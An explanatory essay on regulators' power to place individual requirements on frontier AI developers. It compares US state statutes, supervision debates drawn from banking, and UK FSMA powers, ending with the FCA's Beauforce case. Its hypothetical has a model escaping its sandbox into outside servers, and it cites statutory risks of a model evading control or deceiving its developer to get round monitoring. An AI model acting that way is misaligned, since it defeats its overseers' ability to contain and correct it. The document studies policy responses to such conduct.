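# Regulator-imposed requirements on frontier AI developers, and the discretion to vary them

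## What it means to impose a requirement on one developer

A legislature can regulate the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models by writing duties that bind them all, or by empowering an official to order a particular company to do something or stop doing it. British financial regulators have long been able to give such orders to individual banks and insurers. The power to give them to AI companies is recent, and the US states that have legislated so far have not included it in their laws.

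Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A statute needs a test that a company can apply to itself, and the usual one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. They put heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's client note, treats these definitions as a common state-level template.

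*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so better training methods may one day produce a highly capable model below the compute threshold. A compute threshold is still practical because a developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, and so learn early whether the law will cover it.

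### Rule, requirement, licence condition, penalty

Suppose a company tests a new model that is good at breaking into computer systems. It runs the tests in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model from reaching anything outside. A regulator doubts that the sandbox would contain the model, and orders the company to keep this model off the open internet until its containment has been tested. This hypothetical order helps distinguish four legal instruments that are easy to confuse.

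A general rule binds every company in a class. A legislature could enact one, or an agency could make one by rulemaking, the procedure for issuing binding regulations under powers given by statute. Such a rule might bar frontier developers from connecting a model to the internet before testing its containment. The company in the example would have to comply, and so would its rivals, including any whose sandboxes nobody doubts.

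An individual requirement binds one named company. The containment order is an individual requirement, so it does not bind a rival with an equally capable model. The regulator issues the order because of what may happen next, and the company need not have broken any rule. The order can still look like punishment because it comes from a regulator and burdens the company.

A licence condition presupposes that the company needs permission to carry on the activity. A regulator could write the words of the containment order into a licence to operate the model, and the model would go offline in much the same way. But under a licensing regime the company waits for approval before it starts, whereas under a regime of individual requirements it can go ahead until someone stops it. Breaching a licence condition can also put the whole licence at risk.

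A penalty punishes something a company has already done. If the company connected the model early, in breach of a rule or an order, a court could fine it, but the fine would not take the model offline. The prospect of a fine may deter the company from connecting the model in the first place. Penalties also support the other instruments, because a company that faces no penalty for ignoring an order can treat it much like a request.

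### The four acts

A regulator's power over one developer consists of imposing a requirement, varying its terms (tightening or loosening them), revoking it, and letting it expire on a set date by not renewing it.

Before anyone can impose the containment order, the law must settle who decides, whether a career official, a minister, a panel or a court. It must also settle the trigger, which is the set of facts or findings that must exist before anyone may use the power. A legislature might accept reasonable suspicion about the sandbox, or require a proven escape. A regulator that can act without an application from the company or a request from anyone else has an own-initiative power. Where waiting is dangerous, the law may also let the regulator make a provisional order, which lasts a short time and rests on a preliminary finding made before the company has had a full hearing.

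The scope of a requirement also depends on the conduct it covers. "Off the open internet" could mean only that customers may not use the model online, or it could extend to the company's own staff and their experiments, which is where the sandbox problem arises. A requirement could also be remedial, obliging the company to review or repair the effects of what it had already done, for instance by tracing any outside system that the model had reached.

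The rules for varying an order matter when the company builds a stronger sandbox and asks to connect the model to a few approved websites. Depending on the law, one official might be able to grant that in an afternoon, or the regulator might have to make a new decision based on new evidence. Tightening the order is harder. If the regulator learns that the model can also get out through an email tool and adds email to the order, the company will want the same hearing it had the first time.

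The order can be revoked when it meets the condition "until its containment has been tested", but somebody has to run the test, choose the standard and decide whether the sandbox passed. An order that does not settle those points could last indefinitely, with the regulator rejecting each test and the company trying to prove that nothing can escape. If the order instead expires after ninety days unless renewed, the regulator has to make its case again, but the order could lapse before the sandbox is secure.

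A company that objects to any of this will want to go to court. In judicial review, the court examines whether the official's decision was lawful rather than deciding the matter afresh. A judge can check whether the regulator had the power and followed the procedure, but will often hesitate to second-guess a technical finding about a sandbox, so most of the judgement stays with the regulator. Discretion is the room the law leaves an official to choose whether and how to act. How well officials use it depends a good deal on supervision, meaning continuing oversight of particular companies by officials who can demand information and impose consequences. Without supervision, a regulator would seldom know enough about one company's sandbox to write a sensible order.

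### What the state statutes leave out

The three state statutes instead require each developer to write its own safety rules, and the state holds it to them. They are California's SB 53, which the AI law database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026; and SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

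Under all three, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report with each new model and report "critical safety incidents" to a state body, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires large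 developers to have a yearly independent audit, which the other two states do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Statute | Takes effect | Ceiling on civil penalties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
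| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The California date comes from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The Illinois bill as the legislature passed it has no effective-date clause, but Latham & Watkins and a National Law Review (2026) summary of the Act both give the date above.

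The penalties are small for the companies they apply to. New York's amendment lowered its maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue, though several violations would add up. The penalty clauses also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must report incidents, but those clauses do not impose a fine if it fails to do so.

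Suppose the model in the example escapes its sandbox and gets into a few outside servers but hurts nobody. The company may not have to report it. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the same is true of unauthorised access to the model's weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour). Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. The only other qualifying incident is one in which the model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside any evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

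If the company files a report, California's Office of Emergency Services reviews it, may share it with the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, and includes it in an anonymised annual summary. SB 53 does not let that office order the company to take the model offline. The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services has no such power under the RAISE Act, and neither does the Illinois Emergency Management Agency under SB 315. The state attorneys general can sue for penalties over missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents or a developer's breach of its own framework, and in Illinois over a missing audit. SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect employees who report dangers. All three statutes preserve remedies under other law, so an attorney general might be able to seek a court order under a different law, on different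 grounds.

So no state body can use these statutes to add a safety requirement for one company. By contrast, the European Commission can itself decide to place a single model in the EU AI Act's systemic-risk class, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains. A bill before the US Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to a National Law Review (2026) list of pending legislation.

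Among the states, New York comes nearest to letting a regulator impose a requirement on one developer. Its office may make rules to implement the Act "as needed", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this with California, where the responsible agency has no broad rulemaking power. The New York office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements". Morrison Foerster read this as a power to impose such requirements, but "consider" is weaker than "impose", and a developer that disliked a new reporting rule would probably argue the point. On either reading, the extra duties concern information and are set by rules for the whole class of developers. Such a rule could still have a narrow effect. For example, a rule requiring more detail after a critical safety incident would affect only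 a company that had had one, and that company would have to give New York a fuller account but would not have to take the model offline.

New York and Illinois also have something like a licence. From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the agency's costs. But the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners, its addresses and its contacts. Neither statute lets the agency refuse a filing because a model is dangerous, or attach safety conditions to it. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing.

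Requirements can vary by developer in one minor respect, the timetable for reporting. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer specifies the other schedule, while in New York the developer proposes it and the office must agree. The New York office can therefore insist on quarterly summaries, but it cannot require monthly ones from a company it is worried about.

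State agencies have little say over which companies the statutes cover. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the Legislature, which alone can make them. The state's Office of Emergency Services may issue regulations only to recognise federal incident-reporting standards that are at least substantially equivalent to California's own. The agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend amendments in their annual reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029. The Illinois Act contains no rulemaking clause.

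SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the Governor vetoed, would have given a state agency more discretion by letting it reset the compute thresholds from 2027. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives two arguments for this approach, that agencies can update rules faster than legislatures and that they know the subject better. A definition in a statute, however, has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. SB 1047's threshold power would have let the agency change which developers belonged to the regulated class, but not treat one of them differently from the rest.

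The closest equivalent to the containment order under the three statutes is therefore a commitment that the company writes into its own framework. The framework must describe how the company manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. If the framework said that no model goes online before a containment test, connecting this one early would be a violation, and an attorney general could sue. But the company chooses the wording, and it can vary or revoke the commitment by amending the framework at any time, provided that it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. None of the three statutes sets a standard for the justification.

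## Whether a regulator should be able to act on its own initiative

Under the three state statutes, a developer can drop a containment test it promised by amending its own framework. If officials could act on their own initiative, they could hold the developer to that test or demand one it never promised. Specialists in AI regulation disagree about whether officials should have that power, and much of their debate repeats an older one about banks.

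### The case for supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Wills argues that governments should oversee frontier developers much as they oversee banks. He describes supervision as combining strong powers to gather information with discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at every level, examine a product before it goes on sale, and require changes when they spot a worrying pattern. They do not have to open a formal investigation first.

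His scheme for AI would begin with a statute that bars developers from certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless they submit to supervision. Developers would then report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information about any system that worried them, and could sit in on internal meetings. In the early years they would mostly spread good safety practice from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a deployment, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. This is formally a licensing regime, since a developer that refuses supervision may not train the model. But an order delaying one company's deployment would still be an individual requirement, made on the supervisor's own initiative.

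In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the article that his post summarises, Wills recommends supervision only when three conditions are met: no other approach to regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving discretion to public servants, and supervision could achieve it. He believes that frontier AI meets all three. The first is the hardest to satisfy, because a single workable alternative would defeat it.

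Wills thinks frontier AI qualifies for supervision mainly because the technology changes so fast that a detailed rule would soon be out of date. He also accepts that many of the most serious risks are still speculative. He counts this in favour of supervision, since a supervisor can watch a company closely for years without ordering it to do anything, whereas a strict rule burdens the company from the start. Developers know far more about their systems than governments do, and governments already supervise other industries where this is true, including aviation, nuclear power and drugs.

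Supervision could also extend to models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that to establish whether the law covers a company, a regulator needs to know how much compute the company has used, what its systems can do and how it uses them, but often cannot compel that information until it has established that the law applies. New York's disclosure statement helps because it makes developers identify themselves, but California has no equivalent. Supervisors of the kind Wills proposes would learn of new capabilities before any announcement and could monitor how a developer uses its own AI tools. A regulator without such access would probably never have heard of the doubtful sandbox.

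*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that an agreement among the frontier laboratories to be careful, as an alternative to regulation, does not bind them. It also describes a chain from models through computing power and applications to deployment, which crosses national borders and which no organisation controls as a whole. This limits what any one regulator could achieve, since an order to a developer affects only part of the chain.

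Another argument for the power is that it works as a kind of insurance. *Radical Optionality* recommends strong regulatory institutions with flexible authorities and good access to information, so that governments can respond to dangers that nobody has foreseen. It says this would place almost no burden on AI companies, with taxpayers paying most of the cost. That is plausible while the regulator is only hiring staff and reading reports, but much less so once it delays a launch. Even an unused power imposes some burden, because a company planning a product has to allow for the chance that an official will stop it.

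### Principles first, rules later

A legislature that accepts the case for close oversight still has to decide how detailed the law should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares high-level principles, such as a duty to keep frontier systems "safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. A specific rule is easier for companies to follow and for regulators to enforce, but it goes out of date quickly and encourages box-ticking. A principle can adapt to new circumstances, but it gives companies less certainty and regulators more work.

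They recommend starting mainly with principles, with regulators and independent third parties watching closely, while governments urgently build their own expertise. The regime should become more rule-based as good practice emerges. A few rules could come immediately, for instance on which categories of information developers must report about their models.

Training against misuse illustrates the case for waiting before prescribing specific techniques. For some years developers taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. More recent research suggests that intervening directly on the model's internal representations of harmful behaviour may work better. A rule that prescribed the older technique would have given developers less reason to look for the newer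 one.

Under this approach a regulator might require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Schuett and colleagues add that regulators must be able to correct practices that violate the principles, and that this will probably take considerable flexibility and discretion. Correcting a practice can mean imposing a requirement on an individual developer. A duty to be "safe and secure" binds every developer, but the company in the example has no definite requirement for its sandbox until an official decides that the sandbox is not good enough.

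The recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

- the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly;
- many safety practices are still immature;
- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives diverge from the public interest;
- regulators lack expertise and information;
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules;
- developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

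If one or more of these is wrong, a regime with more rules might be better. American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, starting with concrete rules written by in-house experts and introducing principles later.

As Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, the assumption about incentives gives less support than it seems to. A company that puts profit before safety may read a principle in its own favour, which is a reason to write rules, but it may equally look for ways round the rules, which is a reason to prefer principles. The assumption does support close oversight under either approach.

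The assumption about judging and writing also fits some individual requirements better than others. An official who orders a company to keep a model offline until its containment has passed a test is mostly judging an existing practice, but one who tells the company how to rebuild the sandbox is writing a detailed rule for a single company, which takes the expertise that regulators are assumed to lack. So the argument supports a power to stop something more strongly than a power to redesign it.

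### Regulating the company rather than the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers as organisations and depend less on the properties of each model. Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The state statutes already do this in part, since their heavier duties depend on the developer's revenue as well as its compute.

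Their main evidence that model thresholds fail is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason about a question before answering, and it performed better when it used more computing power while answering, which a training-compute threshold does not measure. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold, which was the same as the one now in the three state statutes.

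Training compute is hard to measure. A developer may restart a failed training run from an earlier checkpoint, or use one model to generate training data for another, and the law has to specify whether that compute counts. If models one day learn continuously while in use, training and use may no longer be distinct.

Some risks do not come from any single model. A developer might protect an important algorithmic secret poorly, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. A highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has some could also be more dangerous together than apart. For this reason, Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks and contrast them with drug makers. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a sound financial product risky overnight, whereas a pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the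 manufacturer does after it leaves the factory.

These arguments support looking at the whole company, as a supervisor does. They do not establish that the supervisor should have wide discretion, and Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on which duties the law should impose. One of their arguments slightly weakens the case for discretion. They expect a spending threshold to need revision less often than a compute threshold, and they think legislators without technical training can keep up with the changes. If so, a legislature can decide which companies to cover without much help from an agency, although it will still struggle to specify what those companies should do.

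### How bank supervisors have used their discretion

American bank supervision is the longest-running example of the power that supporters want AI regulators to have. States oversaw banks before the Civil War, and the federal government joined them with the National Banking Acts of 1863 and 1864. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta, 2025) traces how officials used this power. The history it presents gives opponents of such powers a good deal of material, though the paper does not conclude that supervision was a mistake.

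The legal standard remained vague. In 1954 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, listed eleven functions of supervision, including requiring banks to correct "unsatisfactory or unsound conditions". In 2016 it described supervision more briefly, in terms of banks complying with the rules and operating in a "safe and sound manner". Banks cannot tell in advance from either phrase what they have to do. According to Conti-Brown and Vanatta, supervisors often used their judgement to push banks towards objectives that were not in any formal rule.

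Supervisors' work also expanded from the condition of banks to consumer protection and discrimination, and later to cyber security. Officials now disagree about how far supervisors should consider climate risk. Congress set many of these objectives, but supervisors repeatedly made important policy decisions within them, outside rulemaking and litigation. Policy toward banks could therefore change without a vote in Congress or a published rule.

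Outsiders have trouble checking this, because much of the communication between a bank and its supervisor is confidential by law, and a person who leaks it can go to prison. A bank that suspects its supervisor of treating a competitor more gently would struggle to prove it.

Randal Quarles, then the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, set out the objection of principle in a 2020 speech. He argued that government power should be general, predictable and public, and that officials should consult before they use it. He accepted that the public also has an interest in supervision that is confidential, tailored and quick, and he found these aims hard to reconcile. Some commentators in the banking industry go further and regard significant parts of supervisory practice as illegal, arguing that agencies should have made rules under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal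 agencies act.

The containment order fits Quarles's tests poorly. It applies to one company, which could hardly have predicted it from a duty to be "safe and secure". The regulator may be unable to publish its evidence without revealing the sandbox's weaknesses to attackers, and if the danger is urgent, there may be no time to consult anyone.

Daniel Tarullo, who oversaw bank supervision at the Federal Reserve before Quarles, replied to the legal criticism in a 2022 article. As Conti-Brown and Vanatta summarise it, he concedes that much supervisory action could be challenged under general principles of administrative law, with uncertain results. But he thinks supervision has a strong statutory basis, partly because financial businesses differ so much from one another and partly because a bank and its supervisors have a continuing relationship. Principles developed for other kinds of government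 action therefore fit supervision less well. Conti-Brown and Vanatta add that trying to remove the discretion might also remove whatever makes supervision distinctive.

How far Tarullo's defence applies to AI is uncertain. Like banks, frontier developers differ from one another, and they could have a continuing relationship with a regulator. But the American government has in effect guaranteed the resilience of the financial system, through deposit insurance and less formal commitments. On Conti-Brown and Vanatta's account, supervision exists largely to manage the risk this created for the government. The government has made no comparable promise about AI, and an opponent can say that without one it has no similar claim to a share in running the company. A supporter would answer that the public will suffer the consequences of an AI catastrophe whether or not anyone has promised to cover them.

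The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Conti-Brown and Vanatta expect supervisory assessments to become more important as regulations receive less deference. An American AI regulator might likewise rely more on private decisions about single companies, which are harder for outsiders to see and challenge.

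### Capture, favouritism and the knowledge gap

Opponents of the power also worry that supervisors would become too deferential to the industry they oversee. Wills concedes that this can happen, especially when the industry offers much higher salaries. Bank and nuclear regulators have developed partial remedies. They can move supervisors between companies every few years, make them wait before taking a job with a company they oversaw, and examine the same issue across several companies at once. Discretion also makes such deference hard to detect, because a supervisor who decides to leave a company alone issues no order that anyone could question.

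The opposite danger is that an official is too hard on one company. Keeping one developer's model offline gives its rivals time to catch up, and an official, or a politician pressuring the official, could use that to reward a friend or punish a critic. A general rule protects better against this, because it is difficult to write one that harms only one company. Wills accepts that supervisors might act arbitrarily, but answers that much depends on how legislators design the regime and whom the agency hires. That is true, but not very reassuring to a company that has already fallen out with the government. Protection would have to come mainly from legal limits on discretion.

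Another objection is that regulation entrenches large companies, because they can afford lawyers and compliance staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a high enough spending threshold exempts start-ups entirely, and so reduces the pressure towards market concentration. This answers the objection for the smallest companies, but a developer crossing the threshold would still face a sudden increase in its duties just as it became a serious competitor to the companies already above it.

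Another objection is that officials know less than the people they would be giving orders to. Schuett and colleagues assume this and suggest that regulators bring in independent experts until they have enough of their own. Wills thinks that supervision itself teaches officials about the technology, and that a government unable to match industry pay can still offer interesting public work and real authority. A regulator that waited for expertise before asking for access might never get either. An inexperienced regulator can still do damage, though, and companies would bear the effects of its mistakes while it learned.

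Wills also argues that access to confidential information would make the supervisor a target for hackers, so it would need strong security. He also thinks supervisors might take on more and more subjects and lose sight of the gravest risks, and he would guard against this by defining their task narrowly from the start. The history of bank supervision suggests that a narrow definition may not last, since Congress itself kept adding objectives.

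### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements, such as whether a regulator can hire enough capable people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies produce frontier systems, so teams of the same size would require 75 to 200 people in total. That is a modest number for a government, but they would have to be specialists whom developers also want to hire. Nobody will know how many would accept a public salary until an agency tries to recruit them.

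There is better evidence on whether fixed rules become outdated, though it does not apply equally to every rule. The o1 models show that a compute threshold can miss an important advance when developers change how they build models. Rules about safety techniques look vulnerable for the same reason. A duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours does not depend on how developers train their models, so it could remain useful through several changes of technique. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for technical standards and fairly weak for duties to report or keep records.

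Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, because they concern who should bear the cost of a mistake. Suppose that an order costs a company an amount *C*, and that it removes a probability *p* of a harm of size *H* to other people. If a dollar lost counts the same whoever loses it, the order is worth making when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

If a delay costs the developer $50 million and the possible harm is $1 billion, the figure for property damage in the state statutes, the regulator should act when *p*, the probability of harm, is above 5%. Someone who counts harm to bystanders at twice the company's loss would act at 2.5%. Someone who thinks the state should be twice as reluctant to impose a loss as to let one happen would wait for 10%. Engineers may improve the estimate of *p*, but they have no special authority over how to weigh the losses.

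In practice nobody can estimate *p* with much confidence for a new model, so legislators also have to decide who bears the risk when the evidence is unclear. A regulator that may act on suspicion will harm companies through some false alarms, but one that must have proof will leave the public exposed to some real dangers that nobody could prove in time. People who fear an irreversible catastrophe tend to prefer letting the regulator act on suspicion, while those who fear an overbearing state or the loss of useful products tend to prefer requiring proof.

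### Alternatives to the power

Since Wills defends supervision only where nothing else would work, the case for it depends partly on how well the alternatives perform. One alternative is for legislatures to pass laws faster. This keeps the decision with elected representatives, who have to defend it in public. State legislators are interested in the subject and introduced some 370 AI-related measures in 2026, and New York has shown that a legislature can revise a frontier AI law before it takes effect. But even a fast statute takes months, and legislators do not see confidential test results. A legislature that did learn of the doubtful sandbox would have to pass a law for every developer or single out one company. Singling out one company would raise the same suspicion of favouritism, and the legislature would lack the regulator's technical knowledge.

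General rulemaking is a closer substitute. An agency can publish a draft rule, invite comments, and apply the final version to the whole class, which satisfies most of what Quarles asked for and spares officials from having to single out the company with the doubtful sandbox. But the agency would need to know what a good containment test looks like before requiring one of every developer, and a rule strict enough for the weakest sandbox may burden companies whose sandboxes are sound. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even a competent agency could keep a compute threshold accurate by revising it regularly. Rulemaking still seems the better choice for dangers that develop slowly and are common to all developers, and Schuett and colleagues expect the regime to move in that direction anyway. It works poorly when one company has an urgent problem that its rivals do not share.

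Governments could also license private bodies to do the checking. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) lists designing such "regulatory markets" as one of three ways to build the institutions that make and apply rules, alongside registration for frontier models and for autonomous agents. In a voluntary version, the government authorises and oversees several private bodies, which compete on cost, technical standards and verification methods. A developer that joins one and follows its standards is protected from tort liability (civil claims for damages) when users misuse its systems. A developer that prefers the existing law can stay out.

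Private verifiers could pay industry salaries and change their methods quickly, which answers two of the strongest objections to a government supervisor. But developers may choose the most lenient verifier, and verifiers may lower their standards to compete. The government would have to watch for this and decide when a verifier had become too lenient to keep its licence, which takes much the same expertise and discretion as supervising the developers directly. The voluntary version is also weak in the emergency that an own-initiative power is meant for. If a verifier finds the sandbox unsafe, it can withdraw its approval and the developer can lose its liability protection, but the model can stay online. To take it offline, the legislature would have to make approval compulsory or give someone the power to order a shutdown.

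## How British financial regulators impose, vary and cancel requirements

Two British regulators can order a single financial company to stop trading, and the order can take effect on the day they make it. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* gives them this power and requires a company to have permission before it carries on a regulated activity, such as taking deposits or advising people about their debts. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial companies treat customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks, insurers and some large investment firms.

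The original Act, under the heading *Permission to Carry on Regulated Activities*, already let the regulator at the time vary a company's permission on its own initiative, and do so immediately if it reasonably considered that necessary. Parliament later replaced those sections with Part 4A, which has been fully in force since April 2013 and contains a separate power to impose requirements.

### When the regulator may act

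Section 55L of Part 4A lets the FCA impose, vary or cancel requirements on any of three grounds. The first is that the company is failing, or likely to fail, the threshold conditions, which are the minimum standards for getting and keeping permission to carry on regulated activities. The second is that the company has left a permission unused for at least 12 months. The third is that acting is "desirable" in order to advance one of the FCA's operational objectives, which are to protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote competition.

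The FCA can act when one of these grounds "appears" to it to exist, without showing that the company has broken a rule or that anyone has lost money. On its face, the "desirable" ground covers almost anything, since a regulator can nearly always argue that an order would help consumers. The FCA has narrowed its use of this ground a little through guidance. Its *Enforcement Guide*, whose advice on this subject is now in the FCA's supervision manual, gave the example of a company that appears to have broken the FCA's principles on the treatment of customers so badly that restricting its business is desirable. Such guidance helps companies predict what the FCA will do, but it does not change the statutory ground.

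When someone acquires control of a company, the regulator may impose a requirement if the takeover's likely effect on the company is "uncertain", even if it has no grounds for using its own-initiative power.

The PRA has a parallel power in section 55M of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which it may use to advance any of its objectives. Neither regulator needs the other's agreement, but the PRA must consult the FCA before it imposes or varies a requirement. The FCA must consult the PRA only about companies that the PRA also authorises or that are in the same group as a PRA-authorised company.

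### Choosing and wording the requirement

Once the regulator has a ground, it can impose a new requirement, or vary or cancel an existing one. Section 55J, also in Part 4A, lets the FCA remove an activity from a company's permission, change the description of an activity, or cancel the permission, on largely the same grounds. A requirement leaves the permission in place and controls what the company does with it. Cancelling a permission follows a different procedure, and according to the FCA's handbook (2025), this difference may determine which power the FCA uses.

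A requirement can oblige a company to do something or to refrain from it. The FCA's examples include submitting regular reports on trading results and complaints, keeping large exposures within a limit, and holding a particular amount of capital. Under section 55N of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a requirement can also extend to activities that need no permission, depend on the company's relationship with the rest of its group, refer to past conduct, or expire on a set date. The regulator can still impose a new requirement after one expires.

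The regulators can also freeze a company's assets or have a trustee hold them. Once the regulator notifies the company's bank, the bank may refuse any payment it reasonably believes would breach the freeze, and refusing does not break its contract with the company. If the bank makes a forbidden payment anyway, it owes the regulator the same amount, so the freeze can work even if the company ignores it.

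### Notice, objections and the Tribunal

Section 55Y, the procedural section of Part 4A, requires the regulator to give the company a written notice. The notice must set out the requirement, the reasons for it and the date it takes effect. It must also state how long the company has to make representations (objections and arguments addressed to the regulator) and that the company may refer the matter to the Upper Tribunal, a court independent of the regulators.

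If the notice gives no date, the requirement takes effect only when the matter is no longer open to review, roughly when the time for going to the Tribunal has run out or any case there has ended. By default, a company can therefore contest a requirement before having to obey it. The regulator may set an earlier date, or make the requirement take effect immediately, only if it "reasonably considers" this necessary, given its ground for acting.

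An immediate requirement resembles a provisional order, because the company gets its hearing afterwards. Unlike a provisional order, it does not lapse if the regulator is slow to deal with the company's objections, and section 55Y sets no deadline for doing so. After considering the objections, the regulator can keep, replace or withdraw the requirement, and must notify the company of its decision in writing. The same procedure applies when the regulator varies a requirement. If the containment order in the earlier example were a British requirement, the regulator would have to give fresh reasons and hear the company again to add the email tool.

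The Tribunal's review goes further than judicial review. Section 133 of the Act allows it to consider evidence that the regulator never had and to reach its own view of the facts. In a dispute about a requirement, however, it cannot replace the requirement with one of its own. If it disagrees with the regulator, it sends the matter back for a new decision consistent with its findings.

That independent hearing has become more important because the FCA has changed who makes its decisions. The Regulatory Decisions Committee, which is separate from the staff who build the cases, used to decide on the most serious requirements, but FCA executives at director level or above now do. In *Issuing statutory notices*, the FCA linked its plan for this change to a greater willingness to be assertive. A company's objection now goes to FCA executives, and nobody outside the FCA reviews the case unless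 the company goes to the Tribunal.

### The Beauforce case

Beauforce Corporation Limited, a debt-management company in Monmouthshire, collected payments from people in debt and passed them on to their creditors. It reported income of £3,760 for the year to March 2025. According to the FCA's *Second Supervisory Notice* (2026), in November 2020 a court disqualified the company's only approved senior manager from acting as a director for ten years and found that he had lied on oath. Neither he nor the company told the FCA, which found out in November 2022 while reviewing the register of disqualified directors.

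The FCA first tried to cancel the company's permission. It wrote to the manager in May 2024 to tell him what its enforcement staff would recommend, issued formal warnings that November, and decided in May 2025 to cancel the permission and ban him from regulated work. He took both decisions to the Upper Tribunal in June. By February 2026 the Tribunal had not set a date for the main hearing.

Beauforce kept trading in the meantime. In August 2025 the FCA asked it for a list of customers, bank statements and records showing that it kept customers' money separate from its own. The company sent some of this late and some not at all. It said that it kept its records by hand, file by file, and that its staff had to get customers' payments out first. The FCA extended several deadlines and then made two formal demands under its statutory power to require information.

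On 16 September the FCA invited Beauforce to apply voluntarily for a requirement and gave it a week to respond. Beauforce did not reply. When the FCA telephoned the managing director two weeks later, he said he did not run the business and had not sent the emails that bore his name. In a later call he said he went to the office every week or two, sometimes every six weeks, and that the disqualified manager ran the company.

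The FCA imposed its requirements on 20 November 2025, with immediate effect. Beauforce had to:

- stop all regulated activities unless the FCA agreed in writing;
- leave its own assets and its customers' money untouched, apart from salaries, suppliers' bills and ordinary payments of up to £1,500, or £3,000 for legal costs;
- accept no new money from existing customers;
- return all customers' money by noon on 4 December;
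- tell customers, banks and creditors about the requirements, in wording agreed with the FCA;
- preserve its customer records in the United Kingdom.

The requirements had no expiry date and were to last until the FCA varied or cancelled them, either on its own initiative or on the company's application.

The FCA relied on its objective of protecting consumers and on three threshold conditions, which require that a company can be effectively supervised, has appropriate resources and is fit and proper. It argued that a disqualified man was running the company and that, without the missing records, the FCA could not tell whether customers' money was safe. It had not found that any customer had lost money.

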